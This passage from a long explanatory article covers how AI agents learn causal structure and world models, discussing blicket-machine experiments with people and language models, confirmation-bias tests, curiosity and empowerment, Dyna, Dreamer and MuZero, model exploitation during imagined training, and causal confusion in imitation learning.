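The more obvious method is to try each object alone. Under the "any" rule, A and C light the machine and B and D don't, so four tests identify both the rule and the objects that matter. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays dark in all four tests, and 13 of the 32 hypotheses remain possible. The "all" rule isn't inherently harder to find, but a learner who tests as if the rule were "any" won't identify it this way.

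### Children, adults and who chooses the test

Adults tend to assume that each cause works on its own. In experiments that Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues published in 2014 and 2017, people first saw evidence about how a machine worked, then saw new objects on it whose results fitted both an "any" rule, under which one cause is enough, and an "all" rule, under which causes must act together. After evidence for the "all" rule, four-year-olds applied it to the new objects, while adults mostly went back to "any". In 2019 Adrienne Wente, Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues found the same tendency in adults across cultures and socioeconomic backgrounds. The usual explanation is that children have weaker prior commitments. Adults have met many more causes that work on their own, so "any" is a reasonable assumption for them until they see evidence against it.

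In all those experiments, though, the adults only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own tests. They recruited 306 people and replaced the word "blicket" with "nexiom" so that nobody would recognise the task. One group of 102 tested any combination of four objects and stopped when they were ready. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of somebody in the first. People in a third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's.

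Under the "all" rule, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers. The three groups picked the right rule 82%, 69% and 57% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. With 51 people per group for each rule, the 24-point gap between choosers and watchers in identifying the objects is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

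The watchers saw the same evidence as the people they were paired with. Samiei and colleagues conclude that a test helps most when it answers a question the learner already has in mind. The proposers' result is harder to interpret, because anyone who took another person's result as the answer to their own test was learning from false data, and that alone could produce a very low score.

Choosing the tests also didn't make people efficient. Those who fully solved the "all" machine used 11.2 tests on average, more than twice the required number calculated above. The average for everyone was 9.6, so if the two figures are comparable, the 17 people who failed gave up after about six tests on average, roughly as many as the "any" machine took (6.4).

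### Language models at the same machine

Samiei and colleagues ran six language models on the task, with 24 trials per rule. A trial counts as solved if the model names both the objects and the rule.

| | Solved, "any" rule | Solved, "all" rule | Tests per solved "all" trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
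| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

Every model did worse on the "all" rule, some drastically. GPT-5 solved 92% of those trials, compared with 67% for adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that GPT-5 still fell short of the "top humans", who scored 100%, but they defined that group as people who got everything right. The 24 trials cover the six possible pairs of blickets four times each, with the models' randomness set to zero, so the repeats may add little information.

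GX-Chen and colleagues had found the same bias in an earlier set of models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and looked for its source. Their machine had four or eight objects, and a model could add or remove one object per step, for up to 32 steps. A program that always took the step with the highest expected information gain solved every machine, and it needed about as many steps for "all" as for "any". The models ruled out fewer hypotheses than this program did, especially under "all", and some models sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

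To see whether poor testing was the only problem, the researchers gave the models the results of the ideal program's tests. All of them improved on the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on "all" than on "any", even though the evidence left only one possible answer. So the models both chose uninformative tests and drew wrong conclusions from informative ones.

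GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models the ambiguous evidence from the studies of children and adults, and most of the models answered like the adults. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from text that adults wrote, but they haven't tested that explanation.

Their fix changes the prior. They ask the model for possible explanations, remove duplicates, and treat the rest as equally likely, regardless of how likely the model rates each one. Then they tell it to choose actions that eliminate as many as possible, update the list after each result, and repeat. When the initial list was long enough, the gap between the two rules disappeared on the eight-object machine. Eight objects allow 512 hypotheses, but the method can consider only those the model generates.

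### Tests that can only agree

A learner can also waste tests by checking cases that its current theory already predicts. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. The rule was "increasing". Every triple that fits the guess "even numbers going up by two" also fits that rule, so somebody who tests the guess with 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and cannot discover that the guess is wrong. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced it. They had tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everybody else.

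Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a mistake. If the guess is "increasing" and the true rule is "increasing by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it refutes the guess. This works when the true rule is narrower than the guess, but not when it is wider, as in Peter Wason's experiment, where the rule was much wider than the guesses people typically made.

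In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with eleven language models. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its guess and then proposed a triple. Most models mainly tried triples that fitted their guess, and models that tried more contradicting ones tended to find the rule more often. However, when the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, they solved more games while trying fewer contradicting triples.

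The researchers borrowed two remedies from experiments on people. In the first, the model takes a property of its last triple and constructs a new triple with the opposite property. In the second, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. Any triple that breaks the DAX rule fits the MED rule, so the model has a reason to look for such triples.

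Jhaveri and colleagues report that these instructions raised the share of solved games from 42% to 56% on average, but their results for each model show that this average covers only the six models that reason at length. The other five solved 19% of games without the instructions, 25% with the opposites instruction, and 13% with the two rules.

They also tried to make the habit permanent by training models on the tests that models had proposed under the opposites instruction. Without the instruction, the trained models did better on the number game and somewhat better on the blicket machine, which they hadn't trained on. On the blicket machine, though, they did worse than untrained models that got the instruction. The instruction raised Qwen3-32B's score on that machine from 57% to 86% when the model reasoned at length, but lowered it from 64% to 56% when the model answered directly.

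All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may test better. GPT-5's lead over the other models suggests this, at least in tasks with four objects.

### When the rule changes halfway

Both repairs assume that the model can come up with the right explanation. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) built a blicket machine whose rule changes partway through, and did not tell the agent that this could happen. An agent that considers only fixed rules will find that the evidence contradicts all its hypotheses.

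Claude Sonnet 4.5 received two kinds of support. The first was a fixed plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify. The second was a set of monitors, run by a smaller model, that watched for specific problems. One monitor checked whether a rule that had worked for several trials had stopped working. If it scored the evidence for this at 6 or more out of 10, it added a stage to the plan in which the agent looked for the change.

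Over 1,085 trials, the plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. The monitors kept the agent from settling on the old rule too early. Neither reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time, although there were monitors for both cases. All four researchers were testing their own design and list the company Amigo AI as an affiliation, and the paper was still under review in April 2026.

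Even where the monitors worked, people, not the agent, had come up with the hypothesis that a rule could change. This is the zero-prior problem again. Nobody has shown here that the agent would notice a kind of change for which it had no monitor.

### Curiosity and empowerment

Calculating information gain requires a list of hypotheses, and outside a laboratory that list is usually incomplete. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore look for a simpler drive that would lead an agent to experiment without being told to. One approach is to reward the agent for visiting situations it doesn't yet understand.

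Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, apply this to causal links. Their example is a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. The agent keeps a separate causal graph for each hidden condition, such as whether the door is locked, with a probability for every possible link. Its reward is the total entropy of those probabilities in the current situation, so the reward is highest where the agent is least sure what causes what. To check a link, the agent sets one variable and compares how likely the other's next state is with and without the change. It can identify a graph fully only if, for every link, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two variables. Eberhardt and colleagues use the same kind of test to find the direction of a link.

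The results are mixed. In a simulated chemistry task with unfamiliar states and two noisy variables, under one arrangement of the causal links, the agent predicted correctly 63% of the time, with a spread of 14 points, against 58% for the best rival and 48% for a version without the checks. When the links formed a chain, the three scores were 52%, 51% and 50%.

An agent that seeks whatever it can't predict will watch television static forever, a well-known failure of curiosity called the noisy television problem. The problem mostly affects agents that use surprise as a proxy for information gain, although Yiu and colleagues consider it a weakness of systems that seek information gain. Static doesn't favour any hypothesis over another, so a learner that computed information gain correctly would get none from watching it. Zhao's agent should also stop watching once it is sure that its actions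 don't affect the static.

Yiu and colleagues prefer a drive called empowerment. The agent maximises the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, which is

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action).

The mutual information between an agent's action and the outcome is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and its action determines which one it gets. A light switch gives at most 1 bit, and a dimmer with eight levels gives up to 3 bits. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives 0 bits however often the agent turns it, and so does television static.

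They argue that causal learning and empowerment support each other. An agent with an accurate causal model has more control, and an agent that looks for control will find relations that hold when it acts, which are the causal ones. Infants behave somewhat like this. In a classic study by Carolyn Rovee-Collier, ribbons connected three-month-olds' feet to a mobile, and the infants learned to kick to move it. In similar experiments, infants kept going even when they hardly looked at the result any more, and a 2023 study found that they alternate between kicking and keeping still. Keeping still makes the mobile move less, but it lets them see what happens without the kick.

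Children also seem to learn causes from people's actions before they learn them from events that happen on their own. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light comes on, they will push the car into that block themselves. If the car moves on its own, they look towards the light but don't try to turn it on by pushing the car. Children start to do that at around four.

Yiu and colleagues then tested the idea directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. One machine always made stars of the same size, one made stars that matched the size of the slot, and one made stars of random sizes. When asked for an extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the extra small slot on the size-matching machine (chance was 33%). That machine was also the most popular to keep for work, chosen by 49% of the children and 75% of the adults. For play, 59%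 of the adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines.

That last result fits the theory poorly, because a drive to experiment should show most clearly in free play. The researchers note that children might also be seeking information or choosing more haphazardly. Preferring a machine after watching it also differs from learning how it works by trying to control it.

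A more basic limit of empowerment is that it gives the robot a strong reason to learn how the dimmer works but little reason to learn how rain affects when the resident comes home, because the robot can't change the rain. Yiu and colleagues reply that relations like the one between the moon and the tides still count as causal, since moving the moon would in principle move the tides. But an agent's reward depends on what it can actually do. They also acknowledge that exact mutual information is hard to compute and that nobody has yet worked out a formal connection between empowerment and the mathematics of causal graphs.

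## Learning a model of the environment and practising inside it

Even a well-chosen action takes time, and the robot has only about ten visits a day to learn from. It can learn more from each visit by fitting a world model to its records and practising inside the model overnight. Researchers often call this training in imagination.

### The loop, and how many real steps it saves

The classic version is Dyna, from 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that comes down to six steps:

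1. Act in the real environment.
2. Store the transition, which is a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. Fit the world model to the stored transitions.
4. Pick a state and an action, and use the model to generate the reward and the next state.
5. Improve the policy on this simulated transition.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 k times, then act again.

The agent keeps a value e(x) for every state x, which estimates the total future reward from there. After a move from x to y with reward r, it computes

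error = r + γ·e(y) − e(x),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. It then moves e(x) towards r + γ·e(y), and it becomes more likely to repeat the action in x if the error is positive and less likely if the error is negative. The rule is the same for real and simulated transitions.

Sutton tested this kind of practice in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the program usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without simulated steps, its trips shortened much more slowly, because it learned only one more step of the path on each trip.

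Practising inside a model saves real steps because, without it, the robot learns about only one more step of its route on each trip. Suppose the route to the fridge takes 14 steps, like the shortest path in Sutton's maze, and only the last step earns a reward. On its first trip the robot learns that the last step is good. On the second it learns that the step before is good, since that step leads to a state with a positive value. Learning the whole route this way takes 14 trips, or 196 real steps, even if the robot never takes a wrong turn.

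With a model, one real trip of 14 steps is enough. The robot replays its 14 stored transitions at random, and the value spreads back one step each time it draws the right transition. That takes 14 draws on average and has to happen 13 times, so the robot needs about 182 simulated steps. These replace 182 real steps and take almost no time.

### Dreamer: predicting a summary of the next picture

Sutton's program kept its model in a table with an entry for each combination of square and action. A robot with a camera almost never gets exactly the same picture twice, so it needs a model that generalises from one picture to another.

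In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent that learned a model of its environment from images and practised inside it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) divides their design into three parts, each with its own loss. One network learned to compress each image into a short summary from which it could reconstruct the image. A second learned to predict the next summary. A controller then learned to act from the rewards it collected in the predicted sequences.

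The Dreamer line of agents trains the first two parts together. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version. The model's state consists of a memory h of what has happened so far and a summary z of the current picture x, and the model minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep.

- L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z). This is large when the state is a poor basis for reconstructing the picture x, the reward r, and c, which records whether the episode continues.
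- L_dyn = max(1, KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]). Here q is the summary that the encoder computes from the picture, and p is the model's guess from memory alone. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. This loss changes only the guess.
- L_rep has the same value as L_dyn but changes only the encoder, so that its summaries become easier to guess.

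To discourage empty summaries, which would be the easiest to guess, the max(1, ·) switches off the last two losses once the gap falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Only L_pred then drives the learning.

The policy then practises inside the model in rollouts, which are chains of 16 predicted steps. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited. At each step, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the next state and the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that come after the rollout. Dreamer uses a discount factor γ of 0.997. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 16 steps contribute only about 5% of their total value, so the critic supplies nearly all of the estimate.

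The second version, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), was the first agent to reach human-level Atari scores by learning purely inside a world model. It used 200 million steps of real play per game, about as much as DQN had in Frostbite. The third version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. According to its developers, it was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Larger versions of the model scored higher and needed less real interaction, so more computation could partly replace experience in the environment.

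Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without taking any actions in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded gameplay by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. At 20 frames per second, that is about 183 million steps.

The training has three phases. In the first, the network learns to compress video frames into summaries and to predict the next summary from earlier ones and the actions. The researchers mix the correct summary with random noise, and the loss is mainly the squared distance between the network's reconstruction and the clean summary. In the second phase, the network also learns to predict the players' actions and rewards on 20 tasks. In the third, the policy practises inside the frozen model. Its loss uses only whether an action was better or worse than expected,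 not by how much, and another term penalises the policy for departing from what the human players did.

The part of the network that predicts the next picture gets no information about the task, a design choice that deals with the same confounding as in the kitchen. With that information, it could learn that wood tends to appear when the task is to collect wood, whatever the player does. The policy would then practise in a world where being given that task makes wood appear.

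In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. An agent that started from the pretrained model Gemma 3 and only imitated the recordings made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of video, mostly got no further than making sticks.

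Few of the recordings needed to include actions. When the researchers trained the model on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. With actions for only 10 hours, it got 53% and 75%. V-JEPA 2 had shown a similar pattern with robot arms.

### Predicting less than the whole picture

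Most of the pixels that Dreamer learns to reconstruct make no difference to the task. MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned games without their rules, has no loss for the picture at all. It turns the picture into a hidden state, and for each imagined move it predicts three things. Its loss adds up the errors in them over the next few moves of a recorded game:

L = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error).

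MuZero's policy is trained to match the choice it made after searching through many possible continuations in its own model. Its value estimate is trained to predict the outcome of the game or the rewards that followed. Zidan and colleagues credit MuZero with superhuman performance in several difficult domains. It needed a great deal of play, including 20 billion frames for its best Atari scores in 2020, about ten years at normal speed.

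The weakness of this design is that the model represents only what is useful for the reward it was trained on. If the robot's reward depends only on milk, its hidden state need not represent steam unless steam helps to predict the milk. A robot later given the job of watching the kettle has to learn about steam from the beginning, much as DQN would have had to retrain for a new goal in Frostbite.

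The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 for a design between the two, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, of which V-JEPA 2 is an example. Its loss is the distance between the predicted summary and the encoder's, and serves much the same purpose as Dreamer's L_dyn. But the design has no reconstruction loss to keep the summaries from becoming uninformative, so V-JEPA 2 needs its slowly updated copy of the encoder. The VICReg method adds a penalty when a number in the summary hardly varies between pictures, or when two numbers carry the same information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists variants of Dreamer that replace the reconstruction loss with objectives of this kind.

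### Worlds that a model generates

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a person or an agent can move around in. The first Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the players pressed. One part of the network learned to describe the change between two frames with one of eight codes, and another learned to reconstruct the second frame from the code and the earlier frames. The codes ended up working like buttons for controlling the game. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene from a text description, and a user can explore it in real time for a few minutes.

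DeepMind also develops SIMA, an agent that plays 3D games from the screen and follows instructions in ordinary language. DeepMind first trained the second version, SIMA 2 (November 2025), on human play. The agent then practised on its own, while a Gemini model set tasks and scored its attempts. DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, where it followed instructions in scenes it had never encountered. This makes generated worlds a promising place to test agents, but it is weaker evidence that skills learned there will carry over to reality.

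In September 2025, Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects and often needed many processors for a single scene. They couldn't compare Genie 3 with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Instead, they asked a person to carry out 16 building and survival tasks inside Dreamer 4 and two other Minecraft models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the large version of Oasis, which added big structures to the scene after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

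### Language agents that predict results

For an agent that writes code or uses a computer, the next state is often text, such as the output of a program or the page that appears after a click. The model can then be trained with a language model's usual loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the text that appeared. Code world models, introduced in 2025, learn to predict what a program will do without running it.

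In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should practise mostly in world models and use the real environment sparingly, to collect data and check results. One reason is that real actions can be slow or harmful. A single action in machine-learning engineering can require training a model for days, and an agent that practises in somebody's real accounts could do lasting damage.

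Another reason to practise inside a model is that an agent's policy may go through many updates while it waits for the result of a real action. The standard correction multiplies the result by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If each update raises the probability by 5%, this ratio after 50 updates is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, so one old result can dominate the learning. Common methods cut off ratios far from 1, but the agent then learns almost nothing from the result. A simulated result arrives at once, so the ratio stays near 1.

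Yang also wants these models to predict how much time or computation an action will take, so that an agent can try the least demanding actions first. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper and depends on the model being right about actions the agent hasn't tried.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the robot pushes a cup along the counter, and its model misplaces the cup by 1 mm at each step. The next prediction starts from the wrong position. If each step multiplies the existing error by L, the total error after n steps is

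1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ mm.

| Steps | L = 0.8 (the cup slides along a groove) | L = 1 (flat counter) | L = 1.2 (the cup is close to tipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 16 | 4.9 mm | 16 mm | 87 mm |
| 50 | 5.0 mm | 50 mm | 45 m |

The same model is excellent in the first column and useless in the last.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how much of this can reach the score. Let ε_dyn be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, and ε_rew its largest error in predicting the reward. L_f, L_r and L_π are limits on how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. The return that the model predicts for a policy then differs from the true return by at most

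ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and Lipschitz constants L_r = 1 for the reward and L_π = 0.1 for the policy, a one-step model error ε_dyn of 0.01 can shift the return by up to 0.20 if the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L_f of 0.5, and by up to 0.91 if L_f is 0.9.

The formula holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With Dreamer's γ, that rules out any task in which nearby states can move apart by more than about 0.3% per step, and Timor and colleagues leave those tasks as an open question. In 525 small test problems, the true error never exceeded the formula's limit, but in the median case the limit was about 65 times too high. The limit therefore forecasts the error poorly and is more useful as a guide to design, because it favours summaries in which similar situations stay similar after an action.

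### How the policy exploits the model's mistakes

The calculation so far assumes a fixed policy. Training makes the problem worse because it selects plans that score well in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose the robot compares 100 plans that are all worth 0 in reality, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted value of about 2.5. With 10,000 plans it will be about 3.9, so more practice raises the predicted score while the real value stays at 0.

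The model's errors can be systematic. If steam earned a reward, a policy trained inside a model fitted only to the resident's visits would learn to press the light switch.

A learned reward predictor can have the same problem. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for robots, a small classifier for each task detects from the predicted state whether the robot has finished, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step the classifier marks as finished. A policy could collect that reward in states that only resemble success. For one of the world models they used, the researchers did not train a reward predictor because the model wasn't accurate enough to optimise a policy inside it.

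Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, looked for such flaws in five agents that learn Atari games from 100,000 real actions each, about two hours of play. They froze each agent's finished model, trained a policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score of its own policy | Score of a new policy from its frozen model |
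|---|---|---|
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |

The original scores show how little real experience these methods need, since four of the five agents win easily after two hours. The other column shows that their models are poor simulators. In the models' versions of Pong, the ball vanished or turned around for no reason, and a paddle didn't always respond to the action. Lu and colleagues suspect that small but important objects like the ball get too little weight in training. Each row rests on a single training run, but four of the agents showed the same gap in at least 22 of the benchmark's 26 games. (The researchers left DIAMOND out of the wider test because of the computing cost.)

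Their explanation is that an agent of this kind only needs a model that is roughly right near the situations its current policy gets into, and that new real data keeps correcting the model as the policy changes. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no clear pattern. Fresh data therefore explains only part of the gap.

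An agent's score is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the world model it was trained with will work for another task or for evaluating another policy.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a real recorded state. In the unstable column of the cup example, stopping after 5 steps instead of 16 reduces the error from 87 mm to about 7 mm. A critic then has to estimate the total reward after the rollout ends, and its estimates can also be wrong.

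Another remedy is to train an ensemble, a set of models of the same environment that start from different random settings. Timor and colleagues trace the use of short rollouts from an ensemble to work by Michael Janner and others in 2019. If the simulator switches between the models at random, a policy can't exploit any one model's mistake for long. Where the models disagree, the agent has seen too little, so a designer can reduce the reward there. But an ensemble doesn't help against a mistake that all its members learn from the same data. Five models fitted to the resident's visits would all predict steam from the switch, and they would agree so closely that the reward would barely be reduced.

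Dreamer 4 is protected partly by keeping its policy close to the human players' behaviour, which makes sense for an agent that can't collect new data. Its model's predictions are also trained only on ordinary play, leaving out the extra recordings of successful play that the policy learns from, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often. Lu and colleagues instead strengthened the models by adding a loss for the region around the ball, which improved new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs. All of them still lost, some badly and some narrowly, and the method depended on a person deciding that the ball mattered.

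Fresh real data is the most general remedy for an inaccurate model, and Dyna used it from the start. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* allowed for "ofttimes incorrect world models". Practice changes the policy, and the changed policy reaches situations that the old data didn't cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a method for robots that therefore feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model.

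Real data corrects a model's overly optimistic mistakes much more readily than its overly pessimistic ones. If the model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, the agent goes there and finds nothing, and the next update corrects the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is blocked, the agent stays away and never collects the evidence against it. Sutton saw both cases in his maze. When he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps, two of his three programs found the longer way round after about 800 more. When he instead opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, only one program found it. That program gave itself a bonus proportional to √n for an action it hadn't tried in the real maze for n steps. In a maze that never changes, though, the bonus makes the program keep taking detours to check for changes.

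### What deserves the name "world model"

The narrowest definition of a world model comes from reinforcement learning, where Zidan and colleagues describe it as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Dreamer and MuZero fit this definition, but a video generator that responds only to a text prompt does not, because it takes no action as input. OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards world simulation, and researchers have since argued about whether such systems are simulators or only produce plausible pictures.

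The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li recently tried to accommodate different uses of the term "world model" by dividing these models into renderers, which generate pixels, simulators, which predict how states change, and planners, which propose actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that this sorts models by their output, although a single internal model could produce all three kinds.

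The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing resources. The team puts understanding first and uses prediction to test and refine it. LeCun's position is similar, but he rejects pixel reconstruction as a training goal because it wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the aim, but still wants to measure reconstruction because errors show what the model has lost. The Pong models lost the ball, which supports this concern about lost detail, but they did so even though they were trained partly to reconstruct images.

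Chu and colleagues propose classifying models by what they can do. A first-level model predicts one step. A second-level model strings steps together into rollouts that respond properly to actions and obey the rules of the domain, and a third-level model revises itself when its predictions fail. The researchers measure a model's value by the quality of the decisions it lets an agent make.

The models that Lu and colleagues studied meet that criterion for one use but not for another. At least in the four strong cases, each model let its own agent make good decisions while new data kept arriving. None worked for training a new agent once the model was frozen. The dispute over the name is partly about which use matters. The first may be enough for an agent that will go on learning in one kitchen. A company that wants to train robots in a model before they enter any kitchen needs the second,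 and it should ask for the score of a policy that learned only inside the model.

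## Testing whether the learned model is causal

The Pong models seemed to work when their own agents used them but failed when someone trained a new agent inside them. Similarly, a policy can match an expert almost perfectly on recorded data but fail as soon as it starts acting, because it has learned a sign of the expert's decision instead of the reason for it.

### A driver that copies the brake light

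*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of this flaw. Two identical networks learn to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each frame of a recording. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same frames with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that sees it learns to brake when the light is on.

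Suppose the driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for a second or two each time. A network that brakes whenever the light is on gets two frames wrong each time the driver brakes, so it is right on 98% of frames. It misses the frame in which the driver starts to brake, because the light isn't on yet, and it brakes for one frame too long at the end. When the network drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light only comes on after somebody has braked.

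Giving the network more information made it perform worse. An extra input that predicts well can do little harm to a network that only has to predict, but a network that acts also influences its later inputs. Once the network is driving, the brake light depends on its own earlier actions instead of a human's. De Haan and colleagues found this problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

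Hiding the dashboard isn't always enough, because a network that sees the last few frames can often infer the driver's previous action. Repeating that action is nearly always right, since people rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with this version of the problem. Its method needs only recordings, because the researchers know in advance that the previous action is the misleading signal.

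When nobody knows which signal is misleading, the learner has to find out by acting. De Haan and colleagues separate the picture into factors, train a policy that can work with any subset of them (1,024 subsets for ten factors), and then use interaction with the environment to find the subset that works. They tested this only in simplified settings, where they had added the misleading signal themselves. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler intervention, choosing the state in which each run begins. The method needs no further help from the expert, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions it never hides anything that influences the expert. The paper tests the method on two small problems, balancing a pole on a cart and steering a simple arm.

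### What a change in conditions reveals

A tester could not identify the bad driver from the recording, because the light and the braking always occurred together. The tester has to change something that stayed fixed in the training data.

Suppose the resident in the kitchen starts making tea on 60% of her visits instead of 30%, while her habits with the light stay the same. One model of the old records correctly treats her wish for tea as a cause of whether the light is on, and another reverses cause and effect. Each model needs three probabilities, and both fit the old records exactly.

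| Model | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish causes light | she wants tea | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| | light on, if she wants tea | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | light on, if she does not | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Light causes wish | light on | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| | she wants tea, if light on | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| | she wants tea, if light off | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The correct model has to relearn one number, while the reversed model has to relearn all three. Some researchers have therefore proposed identifying the causal model by how quickly it adapts after a change. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the causal model adapts much faster when the change affects the cause, as it does here. This may not hold for changes in the effect, so a tester needs to know what changed before relying on adaptation speed.

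A harsher test reverses a relation instead of changing a numerical value. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers train a model on a navigation task with two agents, then score it on the same task with the influence between the agents reversed. They also check the score on three predictors: the true dynamics, one that always predicts the average, and one whose predictions have the wrong sign. This check is sensible because a model that has not learned a relation is less dangerous than one that makes confident but wrong predictions about it.

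World models often do poorly when conditions change. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) attributes this to the summaries they compute, in which one number can mix several causes. It adds a module that constrains the parts of the summary to form a causal graph, and reports better predictions under new conditions. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, a model that generates realistic video can still be unreliable for control if it fails to track hidden state or what an action would change.

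### Coping with every change requires a causal model

These tests find flaws in particular models, but they leave open whether an agent could pass every such test without having a causal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent needs no explicit model, because it can always observe the world directly. People who disagree often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that any good controller of a system must be a model of it, but Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proves much less and that its "model" could be trivial.

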